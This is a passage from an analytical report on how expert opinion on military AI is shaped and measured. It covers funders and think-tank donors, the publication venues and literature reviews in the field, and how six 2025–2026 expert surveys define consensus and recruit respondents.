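The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the third large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks. The bank reviewed the design but, according to the paper, had no influence on the data, the analysis or the reporting. A bank has no obvious interest in how people see autonomous weapons. It may have one in how they see finance, which the experts named as one of the three most vulnerable sectors, though nothing suggests that the bank influenced their answers. The core team declared no competing interests and acknowledged that some panellists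 might have them.

The studies also have contributors in common. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the survey of practitioners, was a panellist in the study that the bank paid for and is one of its authors.

### Whether donors change the conclusions

None of this shows that money alters what anyone writes. The most direct attempt to show that it does is *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, published in Responsible Statecraft. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that itself argues for a less military American foreign policy. The article compiles the donor lists of the 75 leading American foreign-policy think tanks, which in 2024 received more than $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from Pentagon contractors. The true sums must be higher, since 30 of the 75 disclose no donors.

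They then compare donations with publications. For instance, CSIS published a brief in favour of Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield, in a year when five companies eligible for contracts on the project each gave CSIS at least $250,000. CSIS is open about its funding, and its *Our Donors* names everyone who gave $5,000 or more. But a match between donations and publications is weak evidence of influence, because companies may give to analysts who already agree with them. To test whether donations change what a think tank writes, a researcher would have to compare its work before and after a donor arrived, or compare similar think tanks with and without the money. The Quincy tracker records funding but does not analyse publications, so it shows where influence is possible but not how often it happens.

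A stronger case concerns military technology. In 2016 the United Arab Emirates, which wanted to buy drones, paid CNAS $250,000 for a study of drone exports. Emails obtained by The Intercept show Michèle Flournoy, then head of CNAS, asking the Emirati ambassador whether the proposal was "what you had in mind". He later praised the study. CNAS then published a report suggesting that American reluctance to sell drones was driving countries towards China, with the Emirates as an example. Its authors may have believed this anyway, as plenty of analysts did. But the emails show that CNAS consulted a client on the plan of a study before the work began, which a statement of editorial independence leads readers to think does not happen.

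Disclosure makes such cases easier to find, but centres report their funding in ways that are hard to compare. RAND gives dollar totals by type of client, CNAS gives dollar ranges, and CSBA, a Washington think tank that studies defence strategy and budgets, lists its sponsors over five years, including BAE Systems, Boeing and DARPA. None of these lists shows who paid a particular analyst's salary.

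### Whether the employer predicts the opinion

If employers influence experts' judgement, experts with different employers should answer the same question differently. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) could check this in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) because they group their 339 experts by type of work: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The policy group includes staff of RAND, CNAS, CSET, the Federation of American Scientists and FLI.

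The study found no systematic differences between the groups' forecasts of AI progress and its effects. The gaps were small and rarely statistically significant. Individual experts differed a lot, but their type of employer was little help in predicting how. Disagreement between individuals accounted for 51 percent of the variation in forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

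The result is weaker evidence about the labs than it looks, because only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. People at the leading labs made up 18 percent of those invited but 8 percent of those who answered. The policy group mixes organisations with very different backers, so if RAND's staff leaned one way and FLI's the other, their answers could cancel out in the average.

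Open Philanthropy, which funded LEAP together with the donor Craig Falls, is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and includes many people who worry about AI catastrophes. On a deliberately broad definition, 28 percent of respondents had ties to the movement, compared with 14 percent of those invited. The overall results barely changed when Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight. This is a useful check on one kind of bias, and few surveys in this field report anything similar.

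LEAP's finding does not cover war, because it rests on the first three rounds of questions, which dealt with AI progress, scientific discovery, and AI's adoption and social effects. LEAP has since held a round on security and geopolitics, and another on catastrophes and cybercrime in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a summary of the catastrophes and cybercrime round by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, compares experts as a whole with the public and with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The median expert put the chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62 percent, compared with 70 percent for the median superforecaster and 35 percent for the public. The experts' opinions thus differ from the public's, but the summary does not divide the experts by employer.

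Other surveys don't show whether a RAND analyst and a law professor differ on autonomous weapons because of who pays them. In the survey of 111 practitioners, 87 percent had worked for the US government, which leaves about 14 people to compare them with. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, by Brandt and Segal for the Council on Foreign Relations, presents its 350 foreign-policy specialists as a single group.

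Employers may influence experts' answers more on security questions than on forecasts. LEAP pays its forecasters partly for accuracy, so they lose money if they shade an answer to please an employer. A question such as whether to ban a weapon has no correct answer to reward. Security questions also affect budgets directly. A ban on autonomous weapons would hurt Northrop Grumman, while a forecast of how well AI will do on a mathematics test in 2030 would not.

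### Corruption or knowledge

Closeness to power can compromise an expert even without bribes. An analyst who needs officials to return her calls learns which criticisms they will forgive. One whose colleagues move to and from the Pentagon may stop asking whether to use a technology and ask only how to use it, without noticing the change. Many specialists accept this reasoning when it concerns the labs. Respondents to the Council's survey listed regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the governments supposed to oversee them, among their main worries. Several practitioners told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that officials without technical skills rely on what vendors say, which lets companies shape policy for profit. A researcher who relies on what the Pentagon says could be influenced in much the same way.

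The argument against relying on outsiders is that they often do not know what they are talking about. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026) presents its survey as the view of the people "actually responsible for national security". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that what such people believe matters even when it is wrong, because they decide how governments use AI. Insiders also see failures that companies do not advertise. One respondent complained that the companies promise everything but "their models fail drastically in NatSec settings today". Much of what the public knows about the errors before the strike on the school in Minab came from officials close to the Pentagon's inquiry.

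When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, the practitioners leaned slightly towards caution. This is evidence against the idea that years in government make people reckless, although the survey reached them through professional contacts and may have overrepresented those who already worried about AI.

Whether an expert's inside knowledge or independence matters more depends on the question. Inside knowledge matters more for understanding how a targeting cell works or why a program fails in the field. On whether the Pentagon should buy the program at all, an insider's ties are a handicap, and her conclusion deserves most weight when it goes against her own interest or rests on evidence that others can check. CSET's work on Chinese procurement rests on such evidence, and its researchers didn't need help from a lab or a general to do it. They also learned from the documents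 that the sellers included both old state contractors and newer firms, according to CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). But a purchase request shows what an army wants, and only an insider could say whether the product works.

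## Where the experts publish and what literature reviews find

Specialists on military AI write for academic journals, policy magazines, think tanks, UN meetings and the online archives where computer scientists post papers, and one person may use several of these in a year. How thoroughly a claim has been checked depends a good deal on where it was published. The outlets that check most carefully tend to be the slowest, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes every month.

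### Academic journals

The editor of a peer-reviewed journal sends promising manuscripts, often without the author's name, to outside specialists who recommend whether to publish, revise or reject them. Reviewers look for gaps in the argument, missing literature and unsupported conclusions. They rarely repeat the research, and they cannot check claims that rest on secret documents or unnamed officials.

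Strategists value three journals in particular. Antonio Calcara and colleagues argued in *International Security* in 2022 that drones have not revolutionised war. The *Journal of Strategic Studies* published Horowitz's 2019 article on how the speed of autonomous weapons affects deterrence. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2021, denies that there is an AI arms race but warns that belief in one could lead rivals to cut corners on testing. Elsewhere, *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races*, a peer-reviewed forum, also rejects the idea of a single race.

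Peer review is stricter at some journals than at others. *Reconstructing International Humanitarian Law for the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Yulian, Kustiawan and colleagues, 2026), published in an Indonesian law journal, maps 621 documents on autonomous weapons and the law. It describes removing duplicates, purely technical papers and papers that mention such weapons only in passing. But the original search also found 621 documents, so the screening seems to have removed nothing. A careful reviewer would have asked why the two numbers match. The journal approved the article two days after its last revision.

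Authors and reviewers now also use AI to write and assess papers. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, the large-scale evidence comes mostly from a few AI and computer-science conferences and selected journals, and may not apply to fields with different habits. This evidence is therefore a weak guide to how well a strategy journal's reviewers assess papers.

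### What delay does to a claim

*Scientometric Study of Research on AI & ML Application in Defence Technology* (Pandey, Chakraborty and Khandal, 2024) covers papers published up to January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. It was submitted that September, accepted in December and published online in April 2024. By then its data were fifteen months old and missed almost everything written about chatbots. Some journals are quicker. *The Geopolitical Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Global Security and International Relations* (Hafeez and Javed, 2026) was published less than four months after submission, but it was submitted eight days before the American campaign against Iran began and could take account of the war only in revisions.

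Publication delay most affects claims about what AI cannot do. Cools and Maathuis (2024) wrote in *Trust or Bust* that AI was worse than people at recognising objects, especially in complex surroundings. The studies they reviewed were published by December 2023 and described systems that were older still. The claim may have been right about those systems, but it does not show how well drones recognise objects in late 2026.

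In their review *The Use of AI and Robotics in Armed Conflicts*, Meslin, ten Thij and colleagues found a 2021 paper whose author still maintained that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist. Other work they reviewed dated the use of these weapons to 2016, counting loitering munitions, which are drones that a person launches and that then find their own targets. Part of this disagreement is about definitions, which more data would not settle. The review also shows that wars enter the literature slowly. Of the 44 papers it covered from 2022 to early 2024, only 8 mentioned the war in Ukraine and 7 the war in Gaza.

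Claims about people and institutions stay relevant longer than claims about particular AI models, because an officer's tendency to trust a machine or a government's fear of falling behind does not change with each new model. A 2019 article on deterrence may still be useful, while a 2024 test of a language model mainly shows what that model did.

### Magazines and think tanks

Policy magazines avoid most of the delay. *War on the Rocks*, *Lawfare*, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and *Arms Control Today* rely mainly on their own editors, who can publish an argument while officials are still deciding what to do. Emelia Probasco's *Foreign Affairs* essay of August 2026 is a recent example. Editors can catch weak arguments and obvious mistakes, but they seldom have the time or knowledge to test technical claims. A magazine's publisher may also campaign for a cause, as the Arms Control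 Association, which publishes *Arms Control Today*, does for arms control.

The distinction between magazines and journals is not clear-cut. Pandey and colleagues list the *Bulletin*, which general readers can follow, as an important source in a collection they describe as peer-reviewed.

Think tanks decide for themselves how to check their reports. Some send drafts to outside readers, while others rely on the author's colleagues, who may share the author's views. GIGA (2026), a policy paper on autonomous weapons from a research institute in Hamburg, shows the kind of error these checks can miss. It opens by stating that no binding international law governs the use of these weapons, then says that weapons deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan contravene two articles of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which is binding on the states that have joined it. The author probably meant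 that no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which is a weaker claim but a true one.

Readers cannot tell from a famous name on a publication how it was reviewed. RAND's *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI* (2025) has a RAND document number, but it is a three-page article that an outside company published with the Royal Air Force.

### Reports of meetings and papers for the UN

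Reports of expert meetings can include views that participants may not want to publish under their own names. But readers have to rely on the organisers, who choose whom to invite and decide what the meeting concluded. The Federation of American Scientists based its 2026 report, *Converging Risks*, on meetings about biological security, cyber operations, nuclear risk and military uses of AI. The report describes as a "common theme" that the danger comes from how capable tools interact with the institutions that use them. It doesn't give the number of participants who agreed, so readers can't tell whether this was a general view or the organisers' own summary.

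The federation also borrows a formula from national security planning, in which risk is threat multiplied by vulnerability and by consequence. AI could raise all three at once by giving attackers new abilities, adding opaque systems in which faults go unnoticed, and leaving less time to respond. The formula is a useful checklist, but policymakers cannot use it to rank dangers without numbers. The federation's advice to ask whether evidence for or against a risk will arrive in time to change course is more useful. Peer-reviewed evidence on many claims about military AI will not arrive in time.

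In February 2026, UNIDIR published a similar report, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, in which Afina (2026) reflects on the regional consultations on military AI held in 2025. According to a note in the report, the views are the author's own and not necessarily those of the UN or the institute's sponsors. Diplomats may still quote such a report as the regions' own view.

Papers that experts submit to UN negotiations usually aren't peer-reviewed, but they can be very influential. In 2016, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote a paper for the UN meetings on autonomous weapons about "meaningful human control", which means, roughly, that a person must understand an attack and be able to stop it. Yulian and colleagues find that this idea is among the main new themes of legal scholarship from 2023 to 2025. Others used the phrase too, so its influence isn't due to Roff and Moyes alone,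 but diplomats were evidently using it years before it became a main theme among legal scholars.

### Preprints and machine-learning conferences

Computer scientists usually post a paper online before any reviewer has approved it. The main archive for these preprints is arXiv, whose moderators screen out material that is off topic or plainly not research but do not judge whether the results are right. Payne published his simulated nuclear crises this way, as *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). A journal might have taken a year to publish the results, and the makers of the models he tested were about to replace them. However, journalists can report a preprint's findings before any other specialist has checked them for errors. Some authors post a preprint of work that will also be formally published. Hatz (2025) released her review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, while the academic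 handbook it belongs to was still in press.

Machine-learning conferences send papers to reviewers and decide within a few months. They also accept position papers, which defend an opinion. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, published one at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements. Inspectors could tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, for example, by the neutrons they gave off, but AI offers nothing comparable to measure.

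Their evidence that language models escalate conflicts is older than the conference date suggests. It comes from two studies. The experiment Schneider co-authored tested models from 2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the other study tested twelve later models, including Claude 3.5 and o3-mini. Both may still be right about a general weakness of such models, but neither tested the models of 2026.

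### What the reviews of the literature cover

Nobody can read everything published in so many outlets, so researchers usually rely on literature reviews. A narrative review is one scholar's informed account of a field. A systematic review lists its search terms and its rules for excluding papers, so that another researcher could repeat it. A bibliometric study uses software to count papers, authors, citations and keywords.

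The review closest to the strategists' debate is a narrative one, Bode's *AI Technologies and International Relations*, published in the RUSI Journal in 2024. Bode sorts scholarship into four established themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. She writes that scholars of international relations studied AI mainly as a weapons issue early in this century, and that the field grew rapidly only after 2020.

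Bode finds two camps in the work on AI and the balance of power. One treats AI as so important to a state's strength that competition over it seems almost inevitable. The other, made up largely of specialists in military innovation, doubts that AI is so revolutionary. In her view, strategists have mostly added AI to their existing theories, treating it either as a neutral tool or as a force with its own logic, to which states can only adapt.

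Scholars are challenging this in three emerging themes. They are rethinking what technology is, looking for alternatives to the picture of an AI arms race, and asking who actually takes part in governing AI. Bode's own work on how military practice changes norms is close to these themes, and another reviewer might have grouped the literature differently. Burton, in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, a short piece in the same issue, thinks older ideas still help. One is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make others feel less safe.

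Bode reports that states and international organisations generally agree that existing international law is not enough for AI, but disagree about what to add. This finding is about governments' positions on AI as a whole, so it does not show what independent experts think about weapons.

The systematic and bibliometric reviews differ greatly in what they searched and how much they kept.

| Review | Subject | Search | Works |
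|---|---|---|---|
| Hatz | Lessons from nuclear history for governing AI | Scopus, Web of Science, arXiv and the web; English only | 43 |
| Cools and Maathuis | Trust in autonomous weapons | Five databases, 2013–2023; English only | 10,354 found, 45 kept |
| Meslin and colleagues | Law and ethics of AI and robots in war | Scopus, Web of Science and a law database, 2012 to February 2024; English only | 162 found, 114 read |
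| Pandey and colleagues | AI in defence technology and operations | Web of Science, 1991 to January 2023; English only | 417 |
| Yulian and colleagues | Autonomous weapons and international law | Scopus, 2014–2025 | 621 |
| Hafeez and Javed | AI and geopolitics | Academic databases and think-tank sites, 2018–2026 | 11, chosen by hand |

Only Hatz offers a finding on arms races that someone might quote as a consensus. She writes that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, though it could include an arms race in military applications. She cites little evidence of this agreement, with two works for the first claim (an article by Matthijs Maas and another work in a footnote) and three for the second. Her sample also omits part of the debate about military AI, because she excluded studies that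 propose extending existing treaties to AI weapons or military decision support.

Cools and Maathuis find recurring worries about whether autonomous weapons are reliable, about people trusting them too much or too little, and about rivals being tempted to strike first. They also credit these weapons with speed, precision and less danger to soldiers. Meslin and colleagues report that legal scholars write mostly about whether such weapons can obey the laws of war, and about who would answer for a mistake. The philosophers and lawyers they read disagree even about whether there is a "responsibility gap", in which no one could be held responsible. Yulian and colleagues conclude that the debate has moved from whether to permit autonomous weapons to how to control them.

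The research covered by the reviews is unevenly spread across countries. Pandey and colleagues find that the United States, Britain, South Korea, India and China published the most, and that other researchers cited American work most. Only 14.63 percent of the 417 documents they reviewed had authors from more than one country, perhaps because of military secrecy. China leads in some narrower engineering fields. Aydin's *Bibliometric Analysis of Scientific Publications on Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles* (2024) puts China ahead of the United States in research on combat drones, and *AI-driven swarm USV operations*, by Hamid, Antariksa and colleagues, ranks it first in a set of 254 publications on swarms of crewless boats.

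These engineers' papers contain few opinions about whether to use the weapons, and Aydin calls the social-science research on combat drones very insufficient. The four reviews limited to English also leave out whatever Chinese, Russian or Arabic-speaking strategists write in their own languages, so a reader could learn a good deal about Chinese engineering but almost nothing about Chinese opinion.

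### Why counting papers does not count opinions

Yulian and colleagues treat citation patterns as the "collective opinion" of scholars. But scholars cite a paper for many reasons, including to attack it, and a prolific author counts once for each article. Specialists who think military AI is a minor matter may never write about it, and editors may find warnings more interesting than reassurances. The literature can therefore overstate experts' alarm, though no review in the table measures by how much.

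The reviewers' selection rules can skew the results further. Cools and Maathuis searched for terms such as "trustworthy", "safety" and "responsibility", which critics of autonomous weapons probably use more than enthusiasts do. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks, so a work concluding that no new rules were necessary was unlikely to be included. Both choices suited the reviewers' questions, but they make the results a poor guide to how many experts are worried.

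The papers a review includes also depend on how the reviewer defines an autonomous weapon. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, count software that only advises on lethal force as an AI-powered autonomous weapon if it poses risks specific to AI. Maven could be a weapon by that definition, but Horowitz and Kahn do not consider it one.

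Literature reviews can rely heavily on a few works. Cools and Maathuis base their warning about first strikes on one paper, which they also cite for the claim that image recognition breaks down in unfamiliar conditions. Hafeez and Javed repeatedly cite Bode's review, so treating the two reviews as independent sources would count some of the same evidence twice.

Software that analyses only words does even worse. Bhattacharjee, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, an article from an Indian defence think tank, tried to learn researchers' "sentiments" from word frequencies and associations. A frequency table counts the word "threat" the same way whether the author affirms or denies the threat. Yulian and colleagues make a related mistake when they take the large distance between "artificial intelligence" and "war crimes" on a keyword map as empirical proof of a gap in the law. The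 distance shows only that authors seldom use the two terms together.

Reading the papers is better than counting words, but most authors' opinions remain unknown. Cools and Maathuis list 46 works in their table (45 in their text) and label 26 of them as position papers. The only one they describe as a study of attitudes to autonomous weapons concerns the American public.

Meslin and colleagues came closest to recording opinions. They noted how each paper treated the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons. Across the two periods they studied, 27 of 114 papers were favourable, 4 were hostile and 73 took no position. The published percentages leave out the other 10. Both supporters and opponents of the campaign could cite these counts accurately, since it had the support of 87 percent of the 31 papers with a clear view but only 24 percent of all 114. The authors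 who took no position may have been undecided or may have been writing about something else, and finding out would require asking them.

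## What counts as consensus and how surveys measure it

Several organisations have surveyed experts about AI and security, and reports of the results often say that experts "agree". This can mean that nearly everyone gave the same answer, or that 51 people in 100 did. An average answer of 50 can mean that most people said 50, or that half said 10 and half said 90. Everyone who signed an open letter agrees with it, but the rest of the profession may not.

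Consensus means that a very large share of a defined group agrees with a defined statement. Anyone who claims expert consensus should be able to say who the experts are, what they agreed to and how many of them agreed.

### How large a share

Saeri and colleagues offer the most exact rule for consensus. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's. Among other things, the panel rated how vulnerable various groups and industries are to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They count an item as a consensus if at least 90 percent of the answers are within one point of the median (the middle answer when all are put in order) and more than 60 percent are equal to it.

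The 60 percent condition matters because experts can meet the 90 percent condition while disagreeing on the answer. If the median is 4, answers within one point of it range from 3 (moderately vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). If 50 of 100 experts choose 4 and another 45 split between 3 and 5, then 95 percent are within one point of the median, but only half chose the same answer. The paper's chart captions mention only the 90 percent condition, so readers cannot tell whether the items marked as consensus met the full rule.

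The experts reached consensus mostly on extreme ratings. When they rated the vulnerability of groups such as AI users and developers, they reached consensus on 81 percent of the ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14 percent of those with a median of 3.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use "consensus" much more loosely in IST's survey of 111 practitioners. Their "areas of consensus" include the view that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, which 96 percent of respondents shared. They also include the view that AI-driven information warfare is a high or critical threat to national decision-making, which 51 percent shared, or about 57 people against 54 if everyone answered. Another "consensus", about chemical and biological weapons, is based on the agreement of 13 of the 25 people who answered that part (52 percent). Only the nuclear statement would meet a threshold of 90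 percent.

The most common answer in a survey may not have majority support. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to name their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but only 26.8 percent of the panel chose that risk. The paper rightly describes this as dispersion.

### Averages that hide a split

The average answer to a survey question can be one that few respondents gave. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked foreign-policy experts to predict how widely the ability to build the most advanced AI would spread by 2035, using a slider from 0 to 100 with two or three actors at one end and dozens at the other. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that the answers clustered towards both ends, with about 46 percent expecting concentration and 54 percent expecting diffusion. The average would fall near the middle,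 but only 10 percent put the slider between 40 and 60.

Answers to a second slider, about whether countries would follow common rules for AI, formed a single cluster. More than 80 percent of respondents chose the less coherent half of the scale, and the mean (32) and median (29) were close together, so here the average describes a view that many respondents held.

The split on the first slider is partly related to age. Of the 95 respondents aged 65 or over, 32 percent expected concentration, compared with 61 percent of the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49. The overall figure therefore depends on how many older people answered, and 41 percent of those who gave their age were at least 65.

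A few extreme answers can also move a mean a long way. The Delphi experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a mean 21 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. Ten experts would produce that mean if they all said 21 percent, or if eight said 5 percent and two said 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues write that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and they did not apply their consensus rule to these estimates. Their headline finding, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes, is based on averages of widely differing estimates.

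Researchers can learn more by asking each person for a range. In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues ask for a low, a middle and a high forecast on many questions, which lets them separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues likewise asked for three dates for the arrival of human-level AI. In their example, someone who answers 2028, 2032 and 2050 sees a 10 percent chance by 2028, an even chance by 2032 and a 90 percent chance by 2050.

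Seventeen of the 111 respondents gave dates in an impossible order, and two more gave them exactly backwards. The researchers reversed the two backward answers and kept only the middle date from the other 17. So about one practitioner in six had trouble expressing uncertainty in numbers, which is a reason to be careful with the survey's other probabilities.

### Letters and petitions

Campaigners often cite open letters as evidence of what experts think. The best-known example in this field is the letter the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published at an AI conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Several thousand AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it, including Stuart Russell, as did famous people from other fields, such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

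The 2015 letter was good evidence that a ban had serious support among people who understood the technology, not only among pacifists and lawyers. But it also said that most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons. No number of signatures can support that claim, because it covers people who did not sign. Nobody counts those who read a letter and decide against signing, and the letter gives them no way to record their disagreement.

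A list of signatories can mislead because it leaves out the experts who disagree. In a March 2026 poll, Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues (2026, *TRIP Snap Poll 24 Report*) asked American scholars of international relations whether they supported the attack on Iran. Of the 947 who answered, 819 opposed it and 91 supported it. A letter supporting the attack signed by all 91 would look impressive, but a reader who saw only that letter would not know that nine times as many scholars opposed it.

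The Global Call for AI Red Lines has the same limitation. A coalition of AI-safety research groups launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and it has more than 300 signatories. They want governments to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses of AI that should be forbidden whatever their benefits. The call leaves open exactly which uses to forbid, so people who want to ban all autonomous weapons can sign it alongside people who only want to keep AI away from nuclear launches. This broad wording attracts signatures but makes them harder to interpret.

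Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the Global Call, FLI's statement on superintelligence and a 2026 letter from more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs as signs that different communities are converging on the need for red lines. The three documents show that the idea has supporters in each community. Showing convergence would require knowing what share of each community agreed at two different dates, and letters don't provide those figures.

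The lab employees are not independent experts, but their letter deserves some weight because they asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace the development of frontier AI, which could cost their employers money.

### Six surveys

Six surveys from 2025 and 2026 come closest to covering the subject. Four are by IST, CFR, LEAP and the Delphi team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The fifth is the poll on Iran, part of a series by the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. The sixth is a survey of strategists that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, conducted for *Global Foresight 2036*.

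| Survey | Dates | Who answered | Recruitment and response | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (IST) | 30 April to 15 July 2026 | 111 US practitioners, 87 percent with government service | Professional contacts and their referrals; 350 invitations, a response of 32 percent | Future of Life Institute |
| Brandt and Segal (CFR) | 30 April to 16 June 2026 | 362 foreign-policy experts, of whom 237 answered every section | Emails to CFR members and partner institutes; no count of invitations | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation |
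| Saeri and colleagues (MIT Delphi) | September to November 2025, in three rounds | 272 AI experts in 37 countries | Researchers' own database, referrals, self-nomination and professional networks; 163 of 826 traceable invitations, or 20 percent | Commonwealth Bank of Australia |
| Murphy and colleagues (LEAP) | Monthly since June 2025 | 339 experts from computing, economics, industry and policy | Invitations to prominent people; lab staff were 18 percent of those invited and 8 percent of those who answered | Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls |
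| Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (TRIP) | 3 to 5 March 2026 | 949 US scholars of international relations | Attempt to reach all 6,088; a response of 15.6 percent | Carnegie Corporation of New York |
| Atlantic Council | November and December 2025 | 447 strategists and foresight practitioners, citizens of 72 countries | The Council's own network | No separate sponsor named |

None of the six surveys specifically samples academic and think-tank specialists on military AI. All of them probably include a few, but nobody can say how many, or how their answers differed from everyone else's.

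IST asked the most about war and weapons, but it mostly surveyed current and former officials. CFR reached more scholars. Of the 232 respondents who described their work, 28 percent, or about 65 people, put international relations or security studies first. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, offered "AI / computer science research" as a separate choice, so a specialist in both had to pick one. CFR also told respondents that these details would allow comparisons between expert communities, but the breakdown Brandt and Segal describe is by age.

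The Delphi panel was mostly independent of the labs. Of those who named an employer, 69 percent worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine people worked for frontier AI companies. However, the study covered AI risk in general. By their own assessment, 84 of the 272 panellists had expertise in a category that combines malware, autonomous weapons and CBRN weapons, so the 84 could include specialists in computer viruses as well as specialists in the laws of war.

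LEAP includes think-tank staff, but Murphy and colleagues sought out the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about the progress and effects of AI. Someone can be prominent in AI without knowing anything about war.

### Who gets an invitation

To sample a profession properly, a researcher needs a list of its members, and TRIP is the only one of the six projects that has one. Its staff start with the American universities in a well-known ranking and add the military academies. According to TRIP's *Snap Poll Methodology*, they then search department websites, CVs and LinkedIn profiles for people who teach or study issues that cross borders. They check each person again before adding them to the list.

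A full list lets the researchers see who did not reply. Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues found that women were 34 percent of the scholars on the list but 30 percent of those who replied, and that associate professors were somewhat overrepresented. The mix of universities matched almost exactly. They could not run the same check on political views because nobody knows how all 6,088 scholars vote. Of those who answered the question, 63 percent were Democrats and 3 percent Republicans. That split may describe the profession accurately, or opponents of the war may have been more eager to reply.

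The TRIP poll has other strengths. It reports the number of answers to every question, and scholars give their personal opinion of a policy before they are asked to set politics aside and predict its effects. But the March poll was about Iran and had no questions on AI. The list also leaves out most people who write about military AI outside university politics departments. Jacquelyn Schneider would qualify because the rules include university research institutes such as Hoover, but Paul Scharre at CNAS would not, nor would a computer scientist. The 240 scholars who answered in March and worked mainly on international security would be a good starting group for a survey on military AI, but it would also need to include lawyers, engineers and people at think tanks.

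The other projects recruited at least partly through their organisers' contacts. IST's respondents are a convenience sample, reached through contacts and referrals, and cannot be assumed to represent a wider group. In the foreword, Shanahan and Reiner write that the size of the sample was meant to keep it from leaning too far either way. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it does not correct for how people were recruited. If the organisers' contacts worry about AI more than other officials do, inviting more of them reproduces the same slant.

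Surveys by membership organisations have their own skewed samples. CFR's respondents were 84 percent North American, and 43 percent worked in the private sector, including about 23 people at AI labs or infrastructure companies. Only about half of the Atlantic Council's respondents were US citizens, which made its sample far more international than CFR's, but three-quarters were over 50 and a similar share were men.

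Volunteers may also have skewed the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues could trace 163 of their 272 experts to an invitation or a colleague's referral. The other 109 came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Every applicant had to show either two years of relevant work or three substantial publications, but Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts.

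The panel also shrank, with 214 of the 272 experts completing all three rounds. In later rounds the questionnaire already contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Any increase in agreement between rounds could have come from better arguments or from seeing what most of the panel thought. Anonymity removes the pressure to defer to a famous colleague, but the majority view can still influence experts.

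### What the questions allow people to say

Respondents can only choose from the answers that a questionnaire offers. CFR asked its experts to rank four sources of AI-related escalation, such as autonomous weapons acting without adequate human control. The question was compulsory and had no option for those who think AI makes escalation less likely. A separate question let respondents say that military AI reduces the chance of war between great powers, but those who did still had to rank the four sources. IST's question about military AI included a "no concerns" option, so it is informative that nobody ranked it in their top three.

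IST showed the options to everyone in the same order, which can favour the options listed first. Sixteen of its respondents answered in interviews, where people may give the answer that sounds most responsible.

A question can also have fewer respondents than the survey's total, which is easy to miss. CFR's 362 responses include 119 from people who completed only the first two sections. The questions about military AI and conflict were in the third, so the results for them come from about 240 people. Brandt and Segal summarise these results in a sentence that gives no percentage.

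Definitions make it risky to compare one survey with another. "Catastrophe" is the worst case:

- IST asked about an event caused by AI that kills more than 10 million people before 2050.
- The Delphi experts considered harm by 2030, and counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.
- LEAP's bar was 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

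A higher percentage in one survey than in another may therefore reflect nothing more than a lower bar.

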